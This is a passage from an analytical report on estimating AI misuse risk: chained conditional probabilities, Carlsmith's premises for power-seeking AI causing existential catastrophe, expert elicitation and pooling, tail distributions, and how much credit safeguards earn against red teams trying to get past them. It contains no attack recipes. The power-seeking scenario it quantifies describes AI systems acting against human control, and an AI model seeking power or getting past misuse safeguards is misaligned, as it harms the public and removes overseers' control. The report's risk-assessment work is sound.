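The product rule requires each step's probability given all the earlier ones, which is a lot for an expert to keep in mind by the tenth step. SaferAI asked its estimators to condition only on the previous step. Murray and colleagues argue that this shortcut gives the same overall probability because the whole attack fails if any tactic fails.

Conditioning each step only on success at the step before it is exact only if that success carries all the relevant information in the earlier steps. This is the case if nobody can pass step 4 without having passed steps 1 to 3, or if also knowing the results of the earlier steps wouldn't change the probability of passing the next one. Murray and colleagues note that the tactics in their product need not follow the order of the attack, so passing one tactic doesn't guarantee that the attacker has passed those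 listed before it.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of ten steps 90% of the time. The other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time.

| Method | Chance that a random attacker passes all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Condition on all earlier steps (correct) | 17% |
| Condition on the previous step only | 8% |
| Treat the steps as independent | 0.1% |

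Someone who has passed one step is probably skilled and has an 82% chance of passing the next. The shortcut uses that 82% every time, even though someone who has passed nine steps is almost certainly skilled and has a 90% chance of passing the next.

The error in SaferAI's models is probably smaller. Each model fixes the type of attacker and target, which leaves less hidden variation than in the example. The estimators also condition on the AI's benchmark score, so the model captures any link between steps that comes from the AI. And an expert asked about a late step may picture an attacker who has already got that far. But some firms in any category are much better defended than others, and that alone would link the steps. Where such links remain, the shortcut will usually make the estimate too low.

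### Carlsmith's six premises

Chains of this kind are also common in estimates that involve no human attacker. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

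| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that wouldn't seek power is much harder than building versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
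| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never claimed much precision for the original figure. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A reader who now considers the first premise almost certain would get about 8% by changing only that premise's probability, though if such AI arrives early, that might be a reason to change the others too.

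Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report. Twelve of the reviewers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Some of the gaps came from modest disagreements about individual premises. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for three of the six premises. For the other three, he gave 25% instead of 65%, 20% instead of 40%, and 50% instead of 95%. Each of these differs by less than a factor of three, but Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

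Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The two numbers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. Carlsmith calls his own product a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's adjustment was 21 points, and a developer who published only the product would leave out that much of the risk.

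### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo was also one of two reviewers who worried about what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

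Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people tend to make with such lists:

1. They don't condition properly. Even people who know the rule change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so that not every stage on the list is necessary.
3. They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. With enough stages, the product for almost anything then becomes tiny, and a motivated sceptic can always add stages.

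The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* says that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the outset, but that he was wrong to imply that a candidate who had already won four stages would still face even odds at each of the next two.

Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version with three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, probably because he hadn't allowed enough for the fallacy. He also thought the chain should run the other way, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If safety needs five things with an 80% chance each, the chance of safety is 33% and of catastrophe 67%. A pessimist can therefore use middling probabilities to support their view as easily as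 a sceptic can, by listing the steps to safety.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He replies that some outcomes do have many requirements, that an argument with few premises can hide those requirements, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. In a reply added to the post, Kaufman says that his probabilities were conditional, that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely, and that he would like to see the method used more before anyone calls it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

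Another commenter illustrated how hard it is to condition properly. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it might be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Someone estimating some 30 probabilities can't easily revise each one for every such explanation.

Neither side offers systematic data, and one election is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers. Whether it does should depend on how likely the event is. Suppose people shift every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%, so that they report 90% as 86%. An analyst splits an event into equally likely steps, asks about each and multiplies the answers:

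| Number of steps | Result if the true probability is 90% | Result if the true probability is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.27% |
| 6 | 67% | 0.14% |
| 12 | 49% | 0.09% |

Adding steps lowers the estimate in both columns. This makes the estimate for the likely event less accurate, but it corrects most of the error for the rare event, where a single direct question gives an answer 50 times too high. Epidemics caused by lone attackers are rare, so the fallacy is less of a concern for Righetti's model today than it was for Silver's.

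Experts' reluctance to give probabilities near 100% may become more of a problem as AI improves, because more of the steps will then be close to certain. If the true chance of success at each of ten steps is 99% but the experts won't go above 90%, multiplying their estimates gives about 35% for the whole chain, when the correct figure is about 90%.

### How splitting changes people's judgements

There is better experimental evidence about splitting an event into alternatives, and there the judged probability goes up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

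$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If $A$ and $B$ both have a support of 3, people judge $A$ to be 50% likely. If the question then names two ways in which $A$ could happen, and each has a support of 2, $A$ gets a support of 4 and a judged probability of 57%. Nothing about the event has changed.

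In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. Similarly, people in the fault-tree studies gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches.

The format of the questions can push an estimate for an attack either way. Analysts tend to give a step a higher probability when they list more techniques for achieving it and a lower one when they split it into a sequence of smaller steps, though they can describe either change as adding detail.

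### Asking for the outcome directly

If splitting an attack into steps distorts the answer, an analyst could ask experts for the final figure directly. In an online discussion of SaferAI's cyberattack models, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested describing the new AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them for the median annual damage. He expected this to be more accurate than multiplying narrow estimates, especially when the experts know more about the system than its benchmark scores.

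His main reason was that the chain leaves out how attackers and victims react. If attacks become more profitable, there may be many more of them, and if victims lose too much money, they will improve their defences. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack. In a model with a fixed number of attackers, losses double. If the better odds attract 50% more attackers, losses triple, and if defenders then bring the success rate down to 1.2 times its original level, losses are 1.8 times what they were originally. An expert who gives a direct answer can take these reactions into account, at least roughly.

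Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher, defended the narrow questions. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had said they found them easier to reason about, and groups agreed on them more easily. Kryś cited a standard textbook on expert judgement, which points to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions produced better estimates. He acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. Unlike a single total, a chain also shows which step contributes most to the risk, so it can guide defences. He also worried that experts answering one broad question would each imagine a different scenario.

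Roger thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. Asking them only about the steps hides that disagreement, because the organisers have already chosen the structure. Kryś replied that some of the disagreement about totals might come from people interpreting the question differently, which narrow questions help to prevent. But he agreed that leaving out reactions was probably the biggest weakness of the current models, and he wasn't sure that better answers to narrow questions still gave a better total once they were multiplied together.

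Roger seems right about agreement, and Kryś about usefulness. For a numeric limit, a chain also lets outsiders challenge each figure, whereas a direct estimate gives them almost nothing to examine. The chain gives a developer more figures to adjust, but outsiders can see the adjustments. SaferAI hasn't compared the two methods on its models. Kryś said the team would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones, but has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

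### Three checks on a chain

A chained estimate can be checked against a direct estimate of the outcome. Carlsmith did a version of this with a shorter argument. He gave its three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the 5.1% he got from six premises. But he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent, and he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. It is better to get the two estimates from different people, or at least to get the direct estimate before anyone has seen the chain.

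Something like this comparison already exists for bioterrorism. Righetti's chain gives a yearly probability of 0.15% today. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters and experts directly about a major outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3%. The direct question also covered accidents and larger groups, so its answer should be somewhat higher if both estimates are about right.

An analyst can test whether an estimate depends on the number of steps by merging two neighbouring steps into one question, or splitting one step in two, and putting the new questions to fresh experts. If the result changes a lot, the estimate depends on the format. Even a small change can move an estimate across a limit. Righetti rounded $E$, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, from 16% to 20%. This raises the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI from 0.91% to 1.14%, which would take it over a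 limit of 1%. Adding a fourth step with an 80% chance would instead lower the 0.91% to 0.73%.

A chain underestimates risk if it leaves out alternative routes. For each step the model treats as necessary, the analyst can ask someone who didn't build the chain to describe an attack that succeeds without it. The analyst can also check past cases. If 4 out of 20 successful attacks skipped a step, the step isn't necessary, and the model needs a second branch. If a step has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and the model includes only one, adding the other two would make the result 2.7 times as high.

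## Choosing the experts and reducing their answers to one number

Nobody has data on how many people would attempt a biological attack with AI's help, or on how a criminal's chance of success changes with an AI's score on a hacking test. Analysts fill these gaps through expert elicitation, and the result depends on which experts they ask.

Righetti had eleven outsiders review his bioterrorism model. Six were specialists in biosecurity and related fields. The other five were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. All eleven gave their own figures for his parameters and then an overall judgement of the yearly death toll. The last column of the table applies the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses to convert deaths into money:

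| Whose estimate | Median deaths per year, today | With AI | Increase | Value of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six specialists only | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion |

The increase in the first row is six times as large as in the last, and only Righetti's own estimate reaches $100 billion, his threshold for severe harm. He describes the reviewers' figures as similar to his, which is fair given how wide all the ranges are, but differences of this size can decide whether an estimate exceeds a numeric limit.

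### Two surveys and a tournament

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute's summary describes the generalists' results as similar but gives no separate figures for them.

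Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A developer could therefore truthfully quote either the panel's baseline risk of 0.3% or the 1.5% it estimated for a world where AI matches the virologists, as it now does.

A later survey casts some doubt on the higher figure. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people a slightly broader question some months after o3 had reached the milestone, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The two panels may have differed, but people may also overstate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds. The first panel's answers suggest that its members did this. Their median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, slightly lower than their median for the troubleshooting test, even though making the virus is much closer to an attack.

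The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. Righetti quotes survey answers from below 0.01 to 100 on the narrower question of how many STEM graduates per million would attempt such an attack in a year.

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them specialists in biological risk, forecast various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the medians for disasters by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

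| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts gave higher figures except for natural catastrophes, where the groups nearly agreed. For extinction from an engineered pathogen they differed a hundredfold.

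Which group is more worried depends on the question. The experts rated an engineered catastrophe as more likely than the superforecasters did, but large biological attacks as less likely. When the tournament asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median was zero for both attacks by states and attacks by others. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 and 0.038 respectively. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for specific pathways, or that the experts had other pathways in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. An analyst who wanted a low estimate could use the superforecasters' answers on engineered catastrophe and the experts' answers on large attacks.

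### Who agrees to take part

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for SaferAI's study, and nine accepted. The low rate is understandable because the work took each of them weeks or months, but those who accept may differ from those who decline. Suppose 20 of the 43 thought AI would multiply losses by ten and 23 thought it would double them. The median of all 43 answers would be a doubling, but if seven of the 20 and two of the 23 took part, the median would be a tenfold increase. The bias could as easily lower the estimate, for example if the most worried experts were too busy with defence to join.

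Even a balanced panel can change as experts drop out. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the 2022 tournament, only seven completed the final survey that produced the figures in the table. The organisers had also recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Williams warns that these experts don't represent the field.

Righetti recruited a convenience sample of six specialists but deliberately included people who had published different views. He then gave all the reviewers a draft containing his reasoning and estimates. Reading it let them give better-informed answers, but his figures may also have anchored them, a trade-off he acknowledges. Their rough agreement with him is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if they had answered before reading his draft.

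The panels also overlap. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had answered that survey well. This is not improper in a small field, but a developer who cited the survey, Righetti's model and his reviewers as three independent sources would overstate how much evidence there is.

Organisers also decide whether participants may see one another's answers and revise their own. Righetti and SaferAI both allowed this. In Parry and colleagues' second survey, the answers were much closer together after participants had seen the others' forecasts and the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. The participants may have learned something or deferred to the group. Either could narrow the spread, so analysts should publish the first answers as well as the last.

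### Simulated experts

SaferAI's nine risk models needed thousands of estimates, more than any human panel would supply, so a language model playing five cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in eight of them. Murray and colleagues tested this substitute on the ninth model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, for which the nine human experts also gave estimates.

The simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% lower, their product would be about a tenth of the humans'. In some cases, the humans' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the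 simulated one.

Nobody knows the true figure, so the test can't show which panel was wrong. Both panels made odd mistakes. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI. Murray and colleagues accept that their simulated estimates may be systematically too low. For a developer near a risk limit, replacing human experts with a model to save money could affect the estimate more than any safeguard.

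The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is only weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because the same model, with the same training, generated all five experts' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard from September 2026, uses only AI forecasters. Every week, several frontier models search the web and submit probabilities for AI-related and other catastrophes, with short explanations. They also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Asking the same questions every week reveals trends that occasional human surveys can't. But the models may have read the published human estimates, so their agreement with those estimates would not be independent confirmation. Each run also costs little, so a developer using this method privately could keep rewording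 the question until it got an answer it liked.

### Whether accuracy can settle the choice

The institute supports its use of AI forecasters by noting that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The gap was clear in *ForecastBench* (2024), which reported 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.122 for the best AI model, which was no better than the general public.

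Such scores reveal little about skill with rare events. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% will on average score worse than one who says 0.1% by

$$(0.01 - 0.001)^2 = 0.000081$$

That is about 1/300 of the 2024 gap between superforecasters and AI. A forecaster could therefore rank among the best on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of every catastrophe.

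Forecasts of a related event that has already been resolved are more informative. Before Active Site's trial had a result, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would succeed at the core laboratory tasks. The last column is the second figure divided by the first:

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
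| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to both success rates. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell in between. But an estimate of uplift depends on how much AI changes the success rate, and the virologists estimated that ratio more accurately than the superforecasters did.

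There were also no statistically significant differences between the groups. But when Parry and colleagues resampled their data, the superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest in over three quarters of the samples.

The people who forecast the trial most accurately also disagreed widely about the risk. These 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had a median forecast of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. After they learned the trial's result, their median fell to 0.10% and the whole panel's fell to 0.2%. Most of the 65 people who answered again didn't lower their forecast.

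Past errors don't show whether to revise a panel's estimates up or down. Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial and underestimated it in the virology test. A developer could cite the first error to justify lowering its experts' estimates, and a critic could cite the second to justify raising them. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to include them on a panel, though not to exclude everyone else. Reporting each group's estimates separately at least shows how much the choice of experts affects the result.

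### Pooling the answers

Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%. There are three common ways to pool their answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the sorted answers | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | The fourth root of the product | 0.32% |
| Arithmetic mean | The sum divided by four | 2.6% |

The highest result is 26 times the lowest. Under a limit of 1%, the developer would pass using the median or the geometric mean but fail using the arithmetic mean.

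The arithmetic mean, 2.6%, has the clearest interpretation because it is the overall probability of a catastrophe if each expert is equally likely to be right. But one answer accounts for nearly all of that figure, and the person who gave it may have misread the question. Righetti suspected that this had happened with some very high survey answers about how many people would attempt an attack.

Such mistakes don't move the median, but neither does a well-founded warning from a minority. The median would stay at 0.1% even if the fourth expert answered 90%. It can also jump when one expert changes their answer. If one of the other three switched to 10%, the two middle answers would be 0.1% and 10%, and the median, halfway between them, would be about 5%. This is a practical problem when a panel splits into camps. In Righetti's survey data, both the experts and the superforecasters appeared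 to split this way on one of the questions used to estimate the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

The geometric mean treats an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors, which suits estimates that span several orders of magnitude. But a single answer of zero makes the result zero, however high the other answers are.

For a safety limit, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, provided that someone first checks that the experts who gave extreme answers understood the question. Dropping an extreme answer without this check can lower the result as much as switching to the median. Without the fourth expert's answer, even the arithmetic mean is 0.1%.

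The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' answers before or after multiplying the steps together. Suppose an attack requires two steps. One expert gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%, and another gives 90% and 10%. Each expert thinks the whole attack has a 9% chance of success. An analyst who averages their answers for each step gets 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%, a figure neither expert believes. SaferAI avoids this by taking all the values in each simulated draw from one expert. Righetti's reviewers gave an overall judgement as well as the separate parameters, so he could pool the overall judgements directly.

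Medians of separate questions may also be inconsistent with each other, because the experts in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. Righetti's six specialists had a median yearly probability of an epidemic of 0.2% today and 0.6% with AI, but their median deaths per year rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Dividing deaths by probability suggests that an average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people today and 1.2 million with AI. That would mean AI made epidemics less deadly, which probably none of the six believed.

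Pooling ranges raises a similar problem. Suppose three experts give 90% ranges for a yearly probability:

- 0.01% to 0.1%
- 0.1% to 1%
- 1% to 10%

Righetti's method takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, which gives 0.1% to 1%. This is a typical expert's range, and it leaves out the disagreement between experts. SaferAI's method draws equally often from each expert's distribution. If the three distributions are lognormal, the pooled range is about 0.015% to 6.5%, and the mean is 1.5%, compared with 0.4% under Righetti's method. Several of Righetti's reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap, so the choice of method probably affected his group results.

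### Median, mean or 95th percentile

After pooling, the analyst has a distribution of possible values and usually reports one of them. Righetti's headline results give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of his simulation but not its mean. He calls the 50th percentile "expected deaths", a term that normally refers to the mean.

The earlier estimate of 60,000 to 80,000 for the mean with AI comes from fitting a lognormal distribution to his 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart on a logarithmic scale, so

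$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(305{,}000 / 1{,}200)}{3.29} \approx 1.68 \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 4.1$$

Multiplying the published median of 14,000 by 4.1 gives a mean of about 58,000. The fitted curve has a median of 19,000 and a mean of 79,000. Both means are above a limit of 50,000 expected deaths a year. If the limit is 100,000, the distribution's median and mean are below it and only its 95th percentile is above it.

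The gap also affects the uplift. The same calculation for today's risk gives a mean of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year, so the increase due to AI is roughly 50,000 to 70,000 instead of 12,000.

A limit on expected harm is a limit on the mean, though a developer might object that the mean is unrepresentative. In one sense it is, because about four fifths of the fitted distribution lies below it. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the human experts' mean was above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

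With a limit on the 95th percentile, by contrast, a developer passes only if the analyst thinks there is at most a 5% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. This gives the developer a reason to pay for research, because better evidence narrows the range. But it also rewards overconfidence, because an analyst can narrow the range merely by claiming to know more. If the median stayed at 14,000 but the range were half as wide on the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile would be about 56,000 and the mean about 20,000.

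The same problem arises if the limit is on the probability of an epidemic instead of the number of deaths, because the probability is uncertain too. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should put the overall chance at about 5%, the mean of the two. Righetti's central figure with AI is 1.05% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%. A lognormal fit gives a mean of 2.6% to 3.4%. The estimate would therefore meet a limit of 2% a year if judged by the central figure, but not if judged by the mean.

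### The shape of the worst cases

The mean depends heavily on the largest disasters, for which there is the least data. Analysts therefore have to choose a family of distributions, and that choice determines how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

Righetti warned his reviewers about this with an invented example. Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing a million and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. (His text gives the middle case as 100,000, but only a million fits his total.) The average is 1.4 million deaths. He then compared three lognormal distributions that an estimator might use for it. The second column below multiplies each average by his yearly epidemic probability of 1.05%:

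| Distribution | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 100,000 to 1 million | 0.4 million | 4,200 |
| From 100,000 to 10 million | 2.7 million | 28,000 |
| The same, but cut off at 10 million | 1.7 million | 18,000 |

With a limit of 20,000, the developer would fail under the second distribution and pass under the third. The two distributions differ only in whether an epidemic can kill more than 10 million people, as COVID-19 did.

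The choice of distribution family can matter even more. Many researchers describe epidemics with a Pareto distribution, which makes very large events more likely than a lognormal distribution does. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1 million deaths and a 95th percentile of 10 million has a mean of 2.7 million. A Pareto distribution with the same median and 95th percentile has an infinite mean, because ever larger death tolls keep adding to the average, so the analyst has to impose a maximum. If the maximum is the world's population of about 8 billion, the mean is 4.8 million. If it is 100 million, the mean is 2.7 million. The choice of maximum, which few readers would notice, therefore changes the expected deaths by a factor of 1.8.

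A limit on the probability of exceeding a given death toll is less sensitive to the shape of the distribution, up to a point. The following figures again use a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic:

| Deaths exceed | Yearly probability, lognormal | Yearly probability, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.00% | 1.05% |
| 1 million | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 million | 0.0005% | 0.005% |

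The two distributions are nearly indistinguishable up to 10 million deaths. At 100 million deaths, their probabilities differ tenfold, and a limit of 0.001% would fall between them. Historical records are unlikely to show which distribution is right for deliberate attacks, because no such attack has caused an epidemic on this scale.

A single limit of this kind also doesn't reflect how far a disaster exceeds its level. A model that raised the typical death toll from 2 million to 50 million would look no worse under a limit on the chance of exceeding a million. A regulator could set limits at several levels, with lower permitted probabilities for larger disasters. It would also have to specify whether the developer compares the median, the mean or the 95th percentile of each probability with its limit.

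## Giving credit for safeguards against misuse

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year and SaferAI's estimates of dollar losses both assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that detect and block such requests, and banning accounts. Anthropic thinks its Mythos 5 model, without these safeguards, can significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a low risk estimate for that model depends heavily on how effective it assumes the safeguards are.

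The simplest way to give credit is to multiply the uplift by whatever fraction gets past the safeguards:

$$\text{remaining uplift} = \text{uplift} \times (1 - c \times e)$$

Here $c$ is coverage, the share of the uplift that would pass through channels where the safeguards are running, and $e$ is effectiveness, the share of that uplift which they prevent. The safeguard credit is $c \times e$. Safeguards that are 95% effective leave 5% of the uplift with full coverage and 24% with 80% coverage. Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic with AI would fall from 1.05% to about 0.20% with full coverage and 0.37% with 80% coverage, so a developer would meet a limit of 0.25% in the first case but not in the second.

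Credit for safeguards applies only to the uplift, because a chatbot's filters don't stop people who never use a chatbot. Taking 95% off Righetti's whole 1.05% would wrongly put the risk at 0.05%, a third of today's level.

Estimates also have to measure coverage as a share of the risk, which may differ from the share of traffic. If classifiers check 99% of a company's traffic but 20% of the dangerous use goes through the other 1%, coverage is 80%.

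### When layers fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If two layers each stop 90% of dangerous requests, 1% get through when the layers fail independently and 10% get through when they always fail on the same requests. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably be somewhere in between. For example, if the second stops half of what the first misses, 5% get through.

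An analyst therefore needs the second layer's success rate on requests that have already passed the first, as in any chain of conditional steps. Testing each layer separately doesn't measure this rate.

A single fault can also disable every layer at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a fault, and the layers are otherwise independent. Two layers then let through about 3% on average instead of 1%. Adding a third layer that stops 90% reduces this only to 2.1%, although multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.1%.

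### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

The most detailed published method for estimating how much credit to give safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and outside researchers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to find what measured level of safeguard performance corresponds to a given level of risk.

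The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, meaning people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how long each person took. It measures the delay from account bans in a separate test and adds it to the total time.

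The result is a curve showing how much time an attacker would lose to the safeguards. An "uplift model" converts this delay into risk, on the theory that some attackers will give up if an attack takes longer. For each world (no AI, AI without safeguards, AI with safeguards), the yearly risk is

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $p(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change only $p(t)$. An attacker who makes $r$ requests at a rate of $Q$ per day would need $r/Q$ days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same progress takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days, where $E(r)$ is the delay.

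Only one of the seven inputs comes directly from testing the safeguards:

| Input | Source | Judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Threat experts | Yes |
| Damage per success | Threat experts | Yes |
| How long attackers are willing to spend | Threat experts | Yes |
| Chance of success without AI, by time spent | Threat experts | Yes |
| Chance of success with unprotected AI, by time spent | Experts, using capability tests | Partly |
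| Requests per day | Experts, using capability tests | Partly |
| Delay from safeguards | Red-team tests | Measured, then adjusted and extrapolated |

The first two inputs cancel out of the credit, because they multiply the risk equally in all three worlds. Attackers' persistence does not cancel out. Suppose an attack takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unprotected model, and red-team tests show that safeguards add 10 weeks. Anyone who keeps going long enough succeeds. Two experts might disagree about how many would:

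| Expert's view | Keep going 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | Safeguard credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most give up early | 20% | 5% | 1% | 79% |
| Many persist | 20% | 15% | 10% | 50% |

In the first row, unprotected AI raises the share of would-be attackers who succeed from 1% to 20%, and safeguards bring it down to 5%, so 4 of the 19 added percentage points remain. In the second row, 5 of the 10 added points remain. The red-team result is the same in both rows, but the share of the uplift that remains is more than twice as large in the second. There is little data on how long would-be attackers persist, though in Righetti's estimates the few STEM graduates who keep going for a year account for most of the successes among STEM graduates.

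Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Another is that the number of attempts is fixed, whereas Righetti assumes that better odds of success would attract more attackers. A third is that attempts are independent, although one person who defeats a safeguard may tell others how.

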